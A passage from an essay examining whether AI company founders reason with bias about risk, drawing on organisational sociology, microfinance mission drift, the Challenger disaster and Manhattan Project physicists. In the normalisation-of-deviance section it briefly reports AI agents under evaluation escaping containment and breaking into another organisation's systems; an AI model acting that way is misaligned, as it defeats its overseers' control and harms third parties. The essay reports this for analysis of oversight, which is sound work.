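Bénabou also found that denial tends to spread down a hierarchy. An engineer has more to dread from admitting that the boss is wrong, because a chief executive's mistakes can ruin an engineer, while one engineer's mistakes usually do the chief executive less harm. If most of a company's staff agree with its founder, their agreement may therefore be weaker evidence than we would expect from so many people.

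AI seems to meet Bénabou's condition for denial to spread, because extinction would harm everyone, including employees who had resigned. But some employees respond to the same danger by protesting or leaving, so people can resist the pressure to deny it. Neither model is evidence that any particular AI company is in denial, but both help us choose which beliefs to check, namely those that would be expensive or frightening to change.

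### Checks an outsider can make

One check is whether founders' estimates of the risk changed after they had something to gain, though new evidence could also have changed them. Suppose a founder put the risk at 20% in 2020 and puts it at 10% now. If equally informed people who also started at 20% but never had a stake now say 17%, new evidence probably explains about 3 points of the fall. The other 7 points need another explanation, such as self-interest or something the founder has learned inside the company.

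Founders who held the same views before they had a company have a better defence against the charge of motivated reasoning, although someone can want to build AI, or to be the person who saves the world from it, long before there is any money in it. Assessors should also track founders' estimates of net risk, not just of the overall danger.

A founder who keeps finding new reasons for the same decision when the old ones stop applying may not be acting on those reasons. Yudkowsky and Soares note that AI researchers now often say they must build superintelligence before China does, and that nobody gave this reason when OpenAI began. Altman's private argument in 2015 was that someone other than Google should get there first. The change could be honest, since Chinese companies are much stronger competitors now. We can test this by asking what the founder would do if the current rival dropped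 out.

Founders can also reveal bias in how they treat bad news. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues describe research in which people focused on evidence for the conclusion they wanted, and examined conflicting evidence more critically when they couldn't ignore it. This can do a lot of damage even if every individual test is honest. Suppose a safety test wrongly passes a dangerous model 20% of the time. If a company accepts the first pass but repeats the test up to twice after a failure, because failures seem suspicious, the probability that it eventually clears a dangerous model is:

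1 − 0.8³ = 49%

A company that repeats a test its model failed would have a reasonable explanation each time, since tests do go wrong. An outsider should therefore ask how often the company repeats tests that its models pass, and whether it set the number of runs before it saw any results.

A founder who says in advance what would make them change course has less room to reinterpret the evidence later. The condition has to be specific enough for someone else to tell when the company has met it. A promise like "We will stop if the danger becomes too great" lets the founder adjust their idea of "too great" as the danger grows, much as the workers adjusted their beliefs to avoid fear. The founder may later have good reasons to revise the condition, but they should be able to point to new information that they would have accepted as a reason when they set it.

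It also matters whom founders must answer to, and when they learn that they must. Kunda describes experiments in which people who expected to justify their judgements to others relied less on first impressions, but only if they knew this before they saw the evidence. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues add that people who must justify themselves to an audience with known views tend to drift towards those views. A founder who reports to enthusiastic investors might therefore become more biased than one who reports to nobody. The best reviewers would be experts whom the founder respects and whose verdict the founder can't predict.

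Founders saying that they know they might be biased is surprisingly unhelpful. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports that warning participants in the motorcycle case about self-serving bias had no effect. The participants expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves.

The researchers had much more success when they asked people to list the weaknesses in their own case. In an experiment with 98 business students, nine of the 26 pairs who received no special instructions failed to settle, compared with one of the 23 pairs who listed their weaknesses. The average gap between the two sides' predictions of the judge's award fell from about $22,000 to under $5,000. The sample was small, but other researchers had also reduced several kinds of bias by making people consider the opposite view.

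We should give founders some credit if they can explain in detail how their plan might make things worse. A useful explanation would include harms that only their company could be blamed for, such as having pushed a particular rival to release a model early. Listing the dangers of AI in general is not enough, because those weaken every AI company's case.

We can check whether people without a stake in the company agree with its founders, but those who know most about a company usually work there and own shares in it. Former employees who have sold their shares are useful witnesses, though some left because they disagreed. Outside experts can also help if the company gives them the same information that its leaders have.

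A survey that only compared risk estimates inside and outside AI companies would be hard to interpret. Employees might give lower estimates because their salaries influenced them, or because people who worry less about AI may be more willing to work on it. Higher estimates would not rule out bias, since someone can think AI is extremely dangerous and still judge their own employer too generously. A better survey would question the same people before and after they joined a company, and ask how they thought the company affected the overall risk.

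Prospective employees can run this check on themselves. Participants in the motorcycle case made less biased guesses when they read the evidence before learning which side they were on. Someone considering a job at an AI company could similarly write down what they think of its strategy, and what would make them leave, before finding out what it would pay.

### What a motive can't show, and the same charge against critics

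A founder with a strong motive may still be right. Suppose a founder has a 95% chance of saying their company reduces the risk if it does, and an 80% chance of saying so if it doesn't. Someone who started at even odds should move only to about 54% after hearing the claim. The founder's opinion is then almost worthless as evidence, but that doesn't count against the claim itself. If the founder argues that rivals have more computing power and weaker safety rules, we can check both points without trusting the founder.

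We should be especially careful with accusations of motivated reasoning because they are easy to make and almost any reply can look like further proof. The accuser can call a founder's good argument a clever rationalisation, or say that only a biased person would believe a poor one. An accusation is fair only if the accuser can say what an unbiased founder would have done differently.

Critics of AI companies have interests too. Yudkowsky and Soares work for a nonprofit whose donors worry about AI, and they have published a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone. They would risk their income, their reputations and probably some friendships if they said the danger was small. Academics who have dismissed the danger for years would be embarrassed if it turned out to be real. An engineer who gave up valuable shares to resign in protest has a reason to keep believing the sacrifice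 was necessary.

Founders usually stand to gain far more money than their critics. A successful founder can become a billionaire, while some critics at nonprofits could earn more at an AI company. But this doesn't show that critics are less biased. The auditors' judgements appeared to shift when they only imagined working for a client, so even a weak attachment may be enough to bias someone. And people can be at least as attached to a cause or a group of friends as to money.

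Critics should therefore face the same checks. Yudkowsky does well on one of them, since he founded an institute to build AI and then changed his mind about building it. But that was more than twenty years ago, and it is fair to ask what evidence would change his mind now. We can also ask whether critics judge reassuring test results more harshly than alarming ones, and whether they have kept the same conclusion while their reasons for it changed.

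Taking a position halfway between the founders and their critics would not reliably correct for everyone's bias. Founders and critics chose their sides, often because they already disagreed, so the truth could easily be close to what one of them thinks, or more extreme than either view. The halfway position would have worked quite well at the debating competitions, because the organisers assigned debaters to sides at random, and the two groups would have agreed on average if nobody had been biased. On the factual questions, debaters on one side gave an average answer of 51.5% and those on the other gave 60.5%, while the adjudicators, who had no side, gave 54.6%.

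## Checking whether the organisation has drifted

A founder could pass every one of these checks and still end up running a company that does what they once warned against. Sociologists have described several ways this institutional drift can happen while everyone in the organisation still believes in its purpose.

### How sincere people change course together

Robert Michels, a German sociologist, was active in the German Social Democrats from 1902 to 1907 and wanted to know why officials had come to dominate a party devoted to democracy. He thought workers could not press their claims without an organisation, and that a large organisation needs full-time officials, who then gain power over the members who chose them. "Who says organization says oligarchy," he wrote (quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Michels, Robert*). Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy*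 (2024) adds that workers who became professional politicians usually stopped being working class, because the party gave them a better income and higher status. They then had their own reasons to protect the party, whether or not this helped other workers.

Sociologists call it goal displacement when something people created as a means becomes an end. A founder might start an AI company to make AI safer. Some years later, thousands of careers depend on the company, and its managers mostly ask how to keep it among the leaders. They can sincerely think that this serves safety, since a bankrupt company has no influence. One way to check for goal displacement is to ask them when closing the company would serve its purpose better than keeping it open. If they can't imagine such a case, the company has probably become an end in itself.

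Michels overstated his finding when he called it an iron law. According to *Oligarchy, Iron Law of*, another encyclopedia entry, democratic theorists have long doubted that the tendency towards oligarchy is universal or inevitable.

Rules can displace goals too. In *Social Theory and Social Structure*, Merton (1957) argued that bureaucracies need staff who follow rules reliably, so they train people to feel strongly about the rules, and the staff then forget what the rules were for. He gave the example of Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. US officials refused Balchen citizenship because he had spent part of the required five years of continuous residence in Antarctica with Byrd's American expedition. Staff at an AI company could similarly run every safety test company policy requires and stop asking whether those tests would detect the danger.

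Organisations also tend to serve whoever supplies what they need. In *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik argued that a supplier has more power when the resource is important, when the supplier is free to withhold it and when there are few alternatives. A charity with 10,000 small donors can lose any one of them with little harm, but an AI company that needs tens of billions of dollars' worth of computing power can turn to only a few investors and cloud providers. These suppliers may never need to give an order, because managers will drop proposals they expect an investor to dislike. If the aims of funders or customers displace the founding purpose in this way, the result is mission drift.

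Imitation can have a similar effect. Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued in 1983 that organisations in the same field become alike because they face pressure from governments and funders, employ professionals with the same training, and copy apparently successful organisations when nobody knows what works best. Nobody knows how much testing makes a powerful AI system safe enough to release, so it is natural for a company to test about as much as its rivals do. This can raise standards if the leading company is careful. But if every company uses the others as its benchmark, they can all become less careful together, and each can still say that it meets the industry standard.

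The membership of an organisation can also change when its members don't. Suppose a company has 50 employees and 80% of them joined because they cared about safety. It grows to 5,000, and 15% of the new employees join for that reason. If nobody leaves or changes their mind, the shares are:

| Employees | Number who joined for safety | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 80% |
| 93 | 46 | 50% |
| 200 | 63 | 31% |
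| 1,000 | 183 | 18% |
| 5,000 | 783 | 16% |

The company now has nearly 20 times as many safety-minded employees as it started with, but they have gone from a large majority of staff to a small minority. They lost their majority when the company had only 93 employees, long before most outsiders would have been paying attention.

Departures can make the change larger. Suppose the company stays at 5,000 employees and replaces everyone who leaves. If 20% of those who joined for safety leave each year, compared with 10% of the others, and new hires are the same mix as before, the share who joined for safety will eventually settle at about 8%.

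People's reasons for joining don't determine how they behave. An engineer who came for the salary may follow safety rules scrupulously, and 40 early employees can still set the direction if they hold the senior posts. The figures matter most in companies where staff opinion restrains the leaders, for instance because the leaders fear losing their best researchers.

### Getting used to danger

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how NASA came to launch the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. On earlier flights, engineers had found erosion in the O-rings, the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, and had documented it openly. But each time a shuttle returned safely, they and their managers became more confident that some erosion was acceptable. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which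 repeated breaches of a safety norm come to seem normal because no disaster has followed.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) describes the night before the Challenger launch. Engineers from Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued against launching because the forecast was below freezing and the seals might fail. NASA had already postponed the launch several times. Engineers had once needed to show that a flight was safe, but the burden of proof had gradually shifted, and now anyone who wanted to stop a flight had to show that it was unsafe. Managers overruled the engineers. On Vaughan's account, the managers sincerely believed that the launch was safe.

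The shuttle's record was much less reassuring than it must have felt. It had flown 24 times without losing a crew. If every flight had carried a 4% risk of disaster, the probability of 24 safe flights would have been:

0.96²⁴ = 38%

A good record is even weaker evidence for AI, because each new model is more capable than those that produced the record.

Barkett and colleagues identify four conditions that allow deviance to become normal. People are under pressure to deliver, they treat past success as proof of safety, those who know about a problem are far from those who make the decisions, and regulators grow too close to the companies they supervise. They trace these conditions through the Challenger disaster, the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX. At Three Mile Island, operators had improvised around small faults for years, so the written procedures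 no longer described how they ran the reactor.

The paper then argues that all four conditions are present at the leading AI companies. Part of this is easy to confirm. The companies compete fiercely, and they write, apply and enforce most of their own safety policies. Several researchers have resigned and said publicly that their employers were putting products before safety.

The claim that these conditions are leading AI companies towards disaster rests on analogy. Barkett and colleagues chose three organisations whose failures investigators had examined exhaustively, so we can't learn from their cases how many organisations worked under the same pressures without a disaster. Nearly every successful company is under pressure to deliver. The paper also cites OpenAI's report that in July 2026, AI agents the company was evaluating escaped containment and broke into another organisation's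 systems. This was a serious failure, but it would be normalised deviance only if staff had seen smaller escapes before and come to accept them.

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They say they have no "smoking gun", and that their evidence would also fit companies that are learning under difficult conditions. They also note that AI companies know far more about this kind of risk than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage, but it is unclear how much that knowledge helps. In the motorcycle experiment, warning people about self-serving bias did not reduce it, and a company can employ experts on organisational failure without letting them delay a product.

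### Testing mission drift on lenders to the poor

The best data on whether outside money changes an organisation's purpose come from microfinance, which provides very small loans to poor people. Many microfinance lenders began as charities and later sought money from investors. Critics feared they would abandon the poor for richer customers, who are cheaper to serve. Researchers can check this fairly easily by looking at loan sizes, because poorer people usually borrow less.

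The most notorious case is Compartamos, a Mexican lender that started in 1990 with grants, some of them from CGAP, a research centre housed at the World Bank. On 20 April 2007 its owners sold 30% of the bank to the public. Investors applied for 13 times as many shares as were available, and most of the buyers were ordinary commercial funds. MicroCapital reports that the sale raised $458 million, and that $150 million of it went to private Mexican investors, including the bank's top executives. It also cites an estimate that borrowers were paying about 90% a year in interest and tax.

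The bank was already extraordinarily profitable when the new shareholders bought in, which doesn't fit the idea that investors corrupted a charity. *What Would Leland Stanford Do* (2007) records that the $6 million the bank's owners had paid in had grown to a book value of $126 million. Among those owners, it reports, the founding charity, the World Bank's investment arm and a fund run by the nonprofit Accion together held 68% of the shares, so organisations with a social purpose had presided over the high interest rates.

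They could defend those rates because profits had helped the bank grow to 616,000 borrowers by the end of 2006. That defence is weaker for the sale because, as *To Whom Should We Be Fair?* (2009) points out, the owners sold existing shares, so the bank received no new money to lend. If Compartamos drifted, it probably did so while its original backers were still in charge and could tell themselves that high profits would eventually help more poor people.

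One bank can't tell us what usually happens. Mersland and Strøm (2010), in *Microfinance mission drift?*, studied 379 lenders in 74 countries, with data from 1998 to 2008. They began with a model of a lender's profits. If we leave out deposits and the risk of default, it implies:

average loan = (cost per client + profit per client) / interest margin

The interest margin is the gap between the rate that clients pay and the rate at which the lender could borrow. Suppose the margin is 30% and each client costs $90 a year to serve. The lender breaks even with an average loan of $300. If investors then demand a profit of $30 per client, the average loan has to rise to $400, which may exclude the poorest. But if the lender also cuts its costs to $60 per client, it can pay its investors and keep the average loan at $300.

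The data fitted this fairly well. Lenders with higher profits per client made larger loans, as the critics had feared, but costs had a larger effect than profits. Across the industry the average loan did not grow, even though income per person in developing countries almost doubled over the period. Lending to groups and in rural areas, two other signs of reaching the poor, increased. Less reassuringly, the lenders reported a weaker preference for female clients. The sample included only lenders that had sought a credit rating, mostly to attract outside funding, so it may not represent the rest.

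Mersland and Strøm left open what happens when a charity turns itself into a company. Wagenaar (2012), in *Institutional transformation and mission drift in microfinance*, studied this using data on 1,558 lenders, 43 of which had changed from non-profit to for-profit. After the change, those 43 made larger loans, and women made up a smaller share of their borrowers.

*From NGOs to banks* (D'Espallier, Goedecke and colleagues, 2016) followed 66 lenders that converted from charities to shareholder-owned firms. Conversion lowered clients' interest rates by about 3.9 percentage points, but the average loan rose from $566 to $1,368, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review. Roy Mersland, who also worked on the study, told the magazine that the lenders might have moved to richer customers, or might finally have had enough money to lend their existing customers what they needed. He also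 said that converted lenders often had to turn away people who lacked documents such as tax cards. This makes it unlikely that the customers stayed entirely the same.

More recent studies disagree in much the same way. Jia and Sun, in *Mission drift or mission fulfillment?* (2023), examined 2,902 lenders from 1999 to 2017 and found no drift, because lenders reached poorer clients even as their financial returns improved. Sherpa, Olarewaju and Egbe (2026), in *Impact of the Increasing Adoption of a Commercial Approach on Microfinance Institutions*, found that more commercial lenders had more borrowers but also made larger loans, which they interpreted as drift. Being more commercial had no significant effect on financial performance, so these lenders may have given up some of their purpose without becoming more secure.

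These findings conflict less than they seem. Only 43 of Wagenaar's 1,558 lenders became for-profit. If all the lenders had started with the same average loan, and those 43 had doubled theirs while the rest stayed the same, the industry average would have risen by less than 3%. A study of the whole industry could easily miss such a change. The evidence therefore suggests that lenders don't generally drift as they age, but are more likely to drift when their ownership changes. Some may have converted because they already wanted richer customers, in which case the change of ownership was a result of the drift as well as a cause.

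Someone assessing an AI company should therefore look closely at any change of ownership, starting well before it takes legal effect. The lenders in the study by D'Espallier and colleagues typically began to change how they worked three to five years before they converted. Drift would be harder to detect in an AI company, because its contribution to safety has no equivalent of average loan size. An AI company also might not get the chance to correct its drift, as a lender can by returning to the poor.

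### Promises that are meant to hold

Founders who expect pressure can adopt a rule in advance to keep themselves from yielding to it. The philosopher Jon Elster analysed such self-binding commitments in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths. He had his crew plug their ears with wax and tie him to the mast, and he told them to tie him tighter if he begged for release. The plan worked because he couldn't reach the knots, the crew couldn't hear the song, and his instructions were clear.

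Most promises by AI companies lack at least one of these features. Usually the company can release itself from a promise by amending its own policy. Suppose that breaking a safety promise would cost a company $50 million in lost trust and departing staff. It will keep the promise as long as a pause in development would cost $10 million, but perhaps not once it has grown and a pause would cost $1 billion. The promise is then much weaker, even though its wording hasn't changed.

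A company needs a way to correct a bad rule, because nobody can predict in detail what AI systems will be like in five years, whereas Ulysses knew exactly which danger he would meet. One compromise is to let the company amend its rules but delay any loosening by a year, so that it can't loosen them to match a product that a rival released last week. Another is to require the consent of somebody outside the company.

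Outsiders can enforce a promise only if they are independent in practice. The US Federal Aviation Administration was supposed to check the safety of the 737 MAX, but Barkett and colleagues note that Boeing employees did much of the work on the agency's behalf. When the agency's engineers raised concerns, their managers overruled them. An AI company's policy on when to stop, such as Anthropic's scaling policy, is weaker still if the company alone decides whether it has complied. Reviewers who own its shares or hope to work there face the same temptations as the company.

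Even a determined outsider cannot enforce vague terms, because the company can reinterpret them as the danger grows. If the terms are precise, staff may follow the letter of a rule and forget its purpose, a problem Merton would have recognised. A company can reduce this problem by stating the purpose alongside the rule and letting an outsider find that it has met the rule but failed the purpose.

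Elster later grew more sceptical about the idea, conceding in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) that many constitutions he had regarded as acts of self-binding were really attempts by some people to bind others. The same may be true of a founder's rules. A rule that restrains employees, successors or rivals does not bind the founder if the founder can change it at will.

### Signs that an outsider can follow

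Safety spending is the obvious place to start, though a company can make the figures look good in more than one way. If it spends 30% of a $100 million budget on safety, and later 5% of a $10 billion budget, its safety spending has risen almost 17-fold while safety's share of the budget has fallen by five-sixths. The total matters if the company claims to contribute to safety research in general, but the share is more relevant if it claims that safety keeps pace with its increasingly powerful systems. The company should also say what it counts as safety and use the same definition every year.

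Where companies don't publish their spending, outsiders can count their safety papers. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) lists 80 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. About 39% were on better ways to train AI with human feedback, which also makes products more useful. Only one was about building simple examples of deceptive AI to test safety methods on, and none dealt with risks from AI systems interacting with each other. The count leaves out unpublished research and is now too old to describe the companies' current work. But someone who repeated it every year could see whether a company was giving up safety research that doesn't help it sell anything.

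Amended rules leave a better record, because anyone can compare the old version with the new one. Barkett and colleagues suggest telling learning from drift by looking at what preceded the amendment. A company that is learning should change its rules after it discovers something about safety, while one that is drifting should loosen them after a rival acts. But AI companies release new models so often that almost any amendment will come soon after a rival's release. We should therefore check whether amendments that loosen the rules follow rivals' releases more often than amendments that tighten them. If both follow equally often, the timing can't distinguish drift from learning.

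Departures from a safety team also need to be compared with the company's ordinary turnover. If 10% of staff leave every year, a safety team of ten has a 26% chance of losing at least two people in a year. A team of 100 would have only about a 0.2% chance of losing 20 or more, so a loss of that size would need an explanation. It also helps to know whether several of the people who left independently gave the same reason, and who replaced them.

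Finally, outsiders can ask who can overrule whom. A safety team or a board may formally have the power to stop a release, but its members may depend on the chief executive for their jobs, or learn about problems only from the managers who want to go ahead. They should also ask who has the burden of proof, since Morton Thiokol's engineers could object to the Challenger launch but could not stop it. A veto that nobody has ever used might never have been needed, or it might exist only on paper. The most useful questions are when somebody last held up a profitable release against the chief executive's wishes, and whether that person still works there.

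## What nuclear physicists did after they gave warning

In 2015, Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" to Musk, borrowing the name of the American project that built the first atomic bombs. Several physicists on that project had also warned about what they were building. Archives have since opened many of their letters and secret reports, so we can trace their reasoning over decades, and we know how things turned out.

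### Leo Szilard

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, realised in London in 1933 that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible. If a neutron splits an atom and the atom releases two more neutrons, these can split two more atoms, and so on. Szilard applied for a patent the next year and in 1936 assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. Nobody yet knew which element would sustain such a reaction.

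After German chemists split uranium in late 1938, Szilard asked physicists in America and France not to publish experiments on the neutrons it released. He later recalled that Enrico Fermi thought a chain reaction was only a remote possibility, perhaps 10%. Their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if we may die of it. Szilard's plan could work only if every laboratory agreed, and it failed when Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway.

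Szilard then tried to make sure that Germany would not be the first to build an atomic bomb. He helped draft a letter, signed by Albert Einstein in August 1939, telling President Roosevelt that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible and asking for government support for research. Szilard worked with Fermi on the first nuclear reactor, which started up in Chicago in December 1942 and led to the reactors that made plutonium for bombs.

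As the danger from Germany faded, many of the project's scientists came to fear an arms race instead (Byers 2002). Szilard took his concerns to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, without success. On 17 July 1945, the day after the first bomb test, he and 69 colleagues in Chicago signed a petition to President Truman (*Szilard petition, July 17, 1945*). They opposed atomic attacks on Japan at least until America had published its surrender terms and given Japan a chance to accept them. Another 67 people signed at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, but according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, neither Truman nor his secretary of war saw the petition before the bombing of Hiroshima.

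Of the five explanations for founders who warn and then build, a sincere and consistent strategy fits Szilard best. He tried secrecy first, built when secrecy failed, and tried to restrain the use of the bomb once Germany was beaten. Germany never came close to having a bomb, so in the terms of the net-risk test, he overestimated the danger if his side stayed out. The mistake was reasonable in 1939, but it shows that an honest, well-informed person can badly misjudge a rival.

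### Joseph Rotblat and those who stayed

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, with a British team in early 1944. *Leaving the Manhatten Project* (Miller, 2005) quotes him as saying he had "convinced" himself that the Allies needed a bomb to deter Hitler from using one. He never meant anyone to drop it, even on Germany.

In March 1944, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, then America's ally. In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat admits that he may not have remembered the exact words, but the remark shocked him. It was also becoming clear that the war in Europe would probably end before the bomb was ready. He still stayed for most of the year because, as he explains in *Joseph Rotblat*, he couldn't be sure the Germans wouldn't find a shortcut. He asked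 to leave when he learned they had abandoned their bomb project, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

When Rotblat was leaving Los Alamos, the head of security there had a thick file of allegations that Rotblat planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat showed that much of it was invented, but the security chief still forbade him to tell colleagues why he was leaving. They agreed on a cover story that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland.

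This silence mattered because, as Glover argued, much of the value of refusing a job comes from its effect on other people. Rotblat's colleagues couldn't follow an example they didn't know about. His departure didn't noticeably slow work on the bomb, and he is usually described as the only scientist who left the project for reasons of conscience.

Rotblat is the clearest case of a sincere and consistent strategy. His reason for working on the bomb implied a point at which he should stop, and he stopped there. But he took nine months to act on his doubts, even though he had no company to run or shares to lose.

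Many of the scientists who stayed had also joined because of Germany. Rotblat wrote that the most common reason they gave for staying was scientific curiosity. They wanted to know whether the bomb would work, and thought the debate about using it could wait until after the test. Others hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the work should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought these groups together were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let someone else decide what to do with their work.

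This is one man's account, forty years later, of conversations with people who may not have known their own motives, but it fits what happened. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the project tested its first bomb ten weeks later. Galison and Bernstein (1989) write in *In Any Light* that a project "conceived in fear of a race against Nazi Germany" had by then "taken on a larger momentum", which is a good description of institutional drift. The scientists who put off the moral question until they had satisfied their curiosity look more like cases of motivated reasoning, while those who feared for their careers knew what was holding them back.

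Rotblat moved into medical physics and spent much of his life campaigning against nuclear weapons. But he wrote that he could not guarantee he would behave differently in a similar situation.

### What the Chicago scientists wanted

By 1945 the scientists in Chicago had finished most of their part of the work and had more time to think about its consequences. In June a committee of seven, including Szilard, sent the government a secret report, *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). It said that fear of a German bomb had been the main reason American scientists started the work. It argued that secrecy could not keep America safe, since other countries already knew the basic facts, and that building more bombs than anyone else could not either, since a frightened rival might strike first.

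They proposed showing the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. If America dropped it on Japan without warning, they thought, other countries would find it hard to trust America when it proposed a ban. Even if a ban was hopeless, they argued, America should keep its bomb hidden to delay the arms race that would follow while it built up its lead. They expected other nations to need three or four years to overcome America's head start, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later.

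The government asked four senior scientists for advice: Fermi, Arthur Compton, Ernest Lawrence and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos. They replied in the *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* (Atomic Archive) that they could see "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They added that scientists had no special competence in solving political and military problems.

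In July, Compton had the Chicago scientists polled. Farrington Daniels, who ran the laboratory there, gave the results in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (1945):

| What to do with the bomb | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use it in whatever way would make Japan surrender soonest with the fewest American casualties | 23 | 15% |
| Demonstrate it militarily in Japan, then offer another chance to surrender before using it fully | 69 | 46% |
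| Demonstrate it in America with Japanese representatives watching, then offer the same chance | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate it publicly, but don't use it in the war | 16 | 11% |
| Keep it as secret as possible and don't use it in the war | 3 | 2% |

Either side could claim that the poll supported it. The first three options all eventually allowed full military use, and 87% chose one of them. But 85% rejected the first option, which was closest to what the government did. The most popular answer was also ambiguous, because a "military demonstration in Japan" could mean bombing a naval base or a city.

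About two thirds of those eligible voted in the poll, and nobody held a similar one at Los Alamos, so we can't say what the project's scientists as a whole thought. The poll does show that people who had built the bomb together and shared many of the same fears disagreed widely about what to do with it. It also shows that their opinions had little influence once the army controlled the bomb.

### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

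The project's scientists had already considered a danger that would have been existential in the strictest sense. In 1942 the Hungarian physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility of a nuclear explosion setting fire to the atmosphere. The heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing more heat and making more nuclei fuse, until the reaction had spread around the world.

Compton was alarmed when Oppenheimer told him that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere. He later said it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, thought from the start that it couldn't happen. Galison and Bernstein describe Teller's first equations as very rough and say more realistic calculations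 at a conference in Berkeley that summer were reassuring.

The physicists reasoned that hot air gains energy when nuclei fuse but also loses energy as radiation. The fire can spread only if the gains are larger than the losses:

safety factor = energy lost / energy gained

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in a report, LA-602. Where they lacked measurements, they chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger, for example about how easily nitrogen nuclei would react. Even so, the safety factor never fell below about 1.6, and any value above 1 means that the fire dies out. Only bombs far larger than anyone was planning could have reached the temperature at which the factor was that low. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect a self-sustaining fire, but they recommended more work because the argument was complex and rested on too few experiments.

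LA-602 is dated August 1946, a year after Hiroshima, so it doesn't show exactly how confident the physicists were before the first test. The best-known estimate of the risk is also doubtful. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. But the calculation in LA-602 compares energy gains and losses and doesn't produce a probability. In a 1991 interview quoted by undefined314, a physics forum user, Bethe called ignition "incredibly impossible".

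If Compton did set such a limit, he did what we would want a founder to do: he named a level of risk that would make him stop. With 2.3 billion people alive at the time, a three-in-a-million chance would have meant about 7,000 expected deaths. The low end of Amodei's range, 10%, is more than 30,000 times as high, although it covers the whole development of AI rather than one test.

Only a small group knew about the danger or could object to it, and the people who judged it wanted the project to go ahead. Teller, who helped to write the reassuring report, was also the keenest advocate of much larger bombs. The public was protected because other physicists could check the calculation using known laws. AI researchers have no comparable equation to predict whether a powerful system will turn against people, so they have to rely much more on their own judgement and any bias it contains.

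### Whether to build the hydrogen bomb

An atomic bomb gets its energy from splitting heavy atoms, while a hydrogen bomb gets much of its energy from fusing light ones. Designers can make a hydrogen bomb more powerful by adding cheap fuel, with no obvious limit. After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, Teller and others urged the American government to develop a hydrogen bomb as fast as possible.

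The government's scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, met that October and unanimously opposed an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. *General Advisory Committee's Majority and Minority Reports on Building the H-Bomb* (Atomic Archive, 1949) shows that they opposed it even though they thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. Six of the eight members present, including Oppenheimer, said that America should never build it, because it might become "a weapon of genocide". Fermi and Rabi called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but wanted to ask other countries to join America in a pledge not to build it.

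The six who signed the majority statement also answered the argument that the Soviet Union might build the bomb anyway. They thought that an American programme would not deter the Soviets from trying, and that the United States could retaliate effectively with the many atomic bombs it already had. The prospect of somebody else building a weapon is a reason to build it only if having your own makes you safer, and they denied that it would.

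In the same report, these advisers recommended making atomic bombs suitable for use on the battlefield, so they were not pacifists. Galison and Bernstein show that Oppenheimer and Fermi supported work on the hydrogen bomb during the war, opposed it in late 1945, and supported it again by 1947. Read alone, their 1949 statements make their objections seem much more settled than they were.

Truman overruled them on 31 January 1950.

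### Hans Bethe's return

In autumn 1949, Teller asked Bethe to lead the theoretical work on the hydrogen bomb. In *Hans Bethe* (1972), an American Institute of Physics interview, Bethe recalled being undecided until he took a long walk with the physicist Victor Weisskopf, who described what a war with such weapons would be like. Bethe refused the next morning. He had mentioned to Teller that he didn't want to lose money by moving to Los Alamos, and Lewis Strauss, one of the officials in charge of atomic energy, later offered to make up the difference. Strauss had apparently mistaken a minor condition for the main one, and Bethe still refused.

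Bethe then opposed the bomb in public. Garwin and Gottfried (2005), in *Hans in War and Peace*, quote his 1950 argument that Americans who fought a war with such weapons would lose "all our liberties and human values" along with many lives. Within three years he had helped to build one. He went back in steps:

| When | What changed | What Bethe did |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 1950 | The Korean War began, and new calculations suggested that Teller's design would fail | Worked on proving that the bomb was impossible |
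| Spring 1951 | Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a design that would work | Decided that America had to build it, because the Soviets could find the same design |
| February to summer 1952 | Los Alamos was preparing the first test | Worked on the calculations and design |
| Autumn 1952 | The test was approaching | Privately asked the government to postpone it |

Each step made sense by itself. But Bethe became more involved both when he thought the bomb wouldn't work and when he learned that it would, so it is hard to say what discovery would have kept him away. Joining a project to prove it impossible also has a weakness, since someone who turns out to be wrong is then well placed to help it succeed.

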